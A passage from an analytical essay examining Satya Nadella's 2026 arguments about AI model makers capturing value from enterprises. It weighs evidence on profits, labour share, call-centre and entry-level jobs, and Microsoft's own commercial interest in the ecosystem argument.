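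In *The Reverse Information Paradox*, a post of 12 July 2026 that PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own* describes in detail, he explained how the leak would happen. The title refers to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962: a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Nadella argued that with AI the buyer is the one who gives information away, because a company that pays for a model must also give up "the proprietary knowledge you must reveal to make that intelligence useful". He called the prompts, tool use and corrections that a company produces "exhaust", and thought the corrections were especially valuable.

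This can happen only if the model maker learns from the data its customers generate by using the model, and contracts often limit that. According to Anthropic's documentation for connecting Claude to HubSpot, a maker of marketing software, Anthropic doesn't train on data shared this way unless customers give feedback or opt in. PPC Land points out that Nadella gave no estimate of how much value customers lose. His argument about dependence is stronger, because a supplier that learns nothing from its customers can still raise prices if their tools and records work only with its model.

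A leak can also benefit the public. If a model maker learned one insurer's best way of detecting fraud and offered it to every insurer, that insurer would lose its advantage, but policyholders everywhere might pay less. This would also be diffusion, which Nadella had called "everything" at Davos. The usual argument for protecting inventions is that companies would invent less if rivals could copy their inventions for free. Patents therefore give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how the invention works. Nadella wants an equivalent of patents for a firm's know-how, but the boundary he proposes would keep the know-how secret, with no expiry date.

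### The June essay

On 14 June 2026 Nadella published *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* on his blog. Climateer Invest (2026) reprints a long extract in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*. Nadella writes that every company will need both human capital, which is the knowledge, judgment and relationships of its people, and token capital, which is the AI capability it "builds and owns". He says the two should form a "learning loop", in which employees' work improves the AI and the AI helps employees learn. He says the key test of a company's control is whether it can replace a general-purpose model without losing "the 'company veteran' expertise" in its own system.

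Nadella's use of the word "owns" brings him closer to Fink, who was concerned at Davos about who owned AI. By June, Nadella thought companies had to own part of AI as well as use it.

Nadella fears that model makers will come to need companies such as insurers less, but he doesn't extend this concern to employees. When a claims handler corrects an insurer's AI, the handler's judgment becomes part of a system the insurer owns, and the insurer then needs the handler less. Nadella writes that human capital "only becomes more valuable" as token capital grows, because people set goals and recognise the patterns that matter most. That may be true of the people who direct the AI, but it is less convincing for someone whose main value to the company was knowing how to settle a difficult claim.

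Nadella compares a future dominated by a few models to the first phase of globalisation, when GDP figures "looked fine on the surface" while outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies. If only a few models capture all the value, he writes, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it".

The history of globalisation supports the first claim better than the second. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. But the United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, and by then most of the lost factories were not going to reopen. Voters were angry, but the political economy tolerated the losses for well over a decade. Nadella's warning might not deter a model maker that expected a similar delay.

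At Davos in January, Nadella warned that the AI boom would be a bubble if only technology firms benefited. In June he worried instead that a few model makers would take value from everyone else, including other technology firms. This could happen even if AI raised productivity enormously. It could also happen without a bubble, since a model maker that kept most of a large gain could justify a very high share price. Investors would lose only if governments then broke up, taxed or regulated the winners, and Nadella's remark about politics suggests that investors should expect this.

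### Profits from chips to models

In 2026 the money was not yet staying with the model makers.

| Business | Period | Operating profit per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2025 | 63 cents |
| Amazon's cloud business | July–September 2026 | 39 cents |
| Google's cloud business | July–September 2026 | 36 cents |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | a loss of 3 cents |

Nvidia's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 73% in the same quarter. The figures for Amazon and Google include ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so they only roughly show what those companies earn from AI. Still, they fit Nadella's January worry about technology firms better than his June worry about models. The suppliers of chips and computing made the large profits, and Microsoft is one of the biggest suppliers of computing.

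A loss today doesn't rule out large profits later. Anthropic may be charging little and building quickly to win customers who will find it hard to leave. Its later profits depend largely on whether those customers still have a good alternative, as the insurer did with the open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month lead gives a model maker little power to raise prices for routine work, since most companies can wait that long.

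Customers were already using the alternatives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through the software company Vercel's service for connecting developers with AI models. The figure measures use, not spending, and Vercel's developers probably switch models more readily than a bank does. Companies had another reason to avoid relying on one supplier after the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models.

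Small models can also beat large ones at a narrow task if a company tunes them, which means training them further on its own data. Microsoft's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* gives the example of AT&T, whose tuned model for analysing its 5G network cost a fiftieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and did better on tests it had not seen. The piece is an advertisement, and Microsoft presumably chose its best cases. But if such results are common, the insurer's alternative will get cheaper and the most a model maker can charge will fall.

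In the third quarter of 2025, profits rose by about 18% at the seven largest American technology companies and by about 12% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index, according to the data firm FactSet. The 12% rise shows that the rest of American business was not being hollowed out at that point, but it doesn't show that AI was helping. Bank profits, for example, can rise because of higher lending or a busy stock market.

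The labour share is the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In American business outside farming, it fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. AI can't have caused most of the decline, which began around 2000.

Building data centres may also lower the labour share without making anyone richer. If an economy produces $100 and workers receive $54, the labour share is 54%. If new data centres then add $2 of output, all of which goes on replacing worn-out chips, the share falls to 53%. Workers still receive $54, and the owners of the data centres make no profit.

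### Does surplus mean fewer workers?

Nadella finally took up the subject of Fink's question in a June interview with the Wall Street Journal, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*. He said executives who see AI as a way to cut costs by eliminating jobs are making a mistake, and asked, "How about we think about reorganizing the jobs?" He admitted that this would involve "a lot of displacement, but there is a path". He also criticised AI companies for telling the public that white-collar jobs were gone while asking for "all the power to build data centers". He added that a better message would not be enough because the industry had to "walk the walk", remarks that Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* also quotes.

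In February Mustafa Suleyman, who headed Microsoft AI under Nadella, predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months, according to Angelo (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*. Microsoft had also cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, so it has not simply reorganised jobs, though that doesn't make Nadella's advice wrong.

Call centres are a good test case because AI can do much of the work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff solve about 15% more problems an hour. A company with the same number of problems to solve would then need about 13% fewer staff, but if better support brought in 15% more problems, it would need as many staff as before.

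Call-centre employment has fallen so far, but by less than 13%. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that it was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Workers who take these pay cuts bear part of the cost of the surplus even if total employment doesn't fall.

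The trend varies by country. In the Philippines, one of the world's largest providers of call-centre services, the industry's association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). The figure includes other outsourced office work, and an industry association has reason to sound optimistic. But companies in rich countries may be sending more work abroad while automating, so jobs can grow in the Philippines even as they disappear in countries like Britain.

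Young people may be losing opportunities before anyone loses a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Experience may protect them, because it gives them tacit knowledge that AI lacks until somebody teaches it.

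Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and the Brookings Institution, by contrast, found no clear disruption to the overall American job market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Both findings can be right. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about a quarter of one percent, too little to notice in national figures.

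The best current answer to Fink is that surplus has meant fewer workers in some jobs and fewer openings for beginners, but not yet fewer workers overall. That could change, because the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to reduce their own workforces slightly over the next three years.

### Microsoft's interest in the argument

Nadella's advice would benefit Microsoft. He tells companies to keep their know-how in a private cloud environment and to add software that lets them switch between models, and Microsoft sells both. Nolan calls the argument "a bit self-serving". She says the same of Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, whom Nadella quotes in his July post. Karp also sells a remedy for the problem he describes. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) describes the title of the June essay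 as "a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred future".

Microsoft would also lose if a few model makers dominated. Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026) described the company as "playing catch-up" with its rivals in June, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had no competitive frontier model. Microsoft would therefore gain if models became cheap and interchangeable. Its licence to OpenAI's models also stopped being exclusive in April 2026, and OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*.

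Microsoft would gain something if OpenAI took most of the value from AI, because it owns part of OpenAI. Fortune reported the stake as 27% in 2025, so an extra $1 billion of profit for OpenAI would be worth at most $270 million to Microsoft. If Microsoft earned the same $1 billion from its own platform, it would keep all of it, so it has more to gain from Nadella's vision.

None of this makes the argument false. The insurer in the example should want low switching costs no matter who recommends them. Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* calls his focus on what organisations learn "a necessary correction" to the usual attention to models. But a seller's interest is a good reason to look for what the advice leaves out, and Nadella says much less about dependence on a cloud provider than about dependence on a model.

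Nadella told Stratechery, in *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that he wants to build one shared system on which every company can have its own "hill-climbing machine", his name for AI that keeps improving in small steps. Suppose the insurer moves its corrections, tests and tuned models into this system. It can now change models cheaply, so the model maker has to lower its price. But if moving the whole system to Amazon or Google would cost $5 million a year, Microsoft can raise its own price. The model maker would then keep only $0.9 million of the $5.4 million in the table, and the other $4.5 million could move up one row to the cloud provider. Ojha similarly writes in *Satya's Convenient Truth* that an ecosystem of many models gives customers more ways out but makes Microsoft "the control plane" through which AI reaches the economy.

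Nadella's test of control should therefore apply to Microsoft too. Could a company leave Microsoft's platform and keep the "company veteran"? In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft promises that a customer's knowledge becomes part of the tuned model and "stays yours". Ownership is worth more if the customer can take the weights away, but Microsoft says its licensed weights will at first be available only through what it calls Frontier Company engagements. Other customers presumably have to run their tuned models on Microsoft's servers, even if the knowledge in them is legally theirs. They can at least get Microsoft's standard models elsewhere, since The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* reports that three other services offer them.

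Nadella also wrote in July that companies would demand the right to train their own models on the output of the models they pay for. Microsoft's platform does not always allow this. Its *Model-specific terms* forbid customers to use the output of models from Black Forest Labs, a maker of image generators, as training data for similar models. Black Forest Labs may have insisted on this rule, which covers only its own models. But Microsoft is evidently willing to sell models with such limits, and Nadella's post did not change any of its terms. Microsoft has benefited from the freedom he wants for others, since it trained its Phi models partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

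Open-weight models come closest to passing Nadella's test. In his December essay, Nadella says Unilever kept control of the intellectual property in its claims system, which runs on tuned versions of such models. A company that holds the weights, its records and its tests can usually move them to another cloud without Microsoft's permission.
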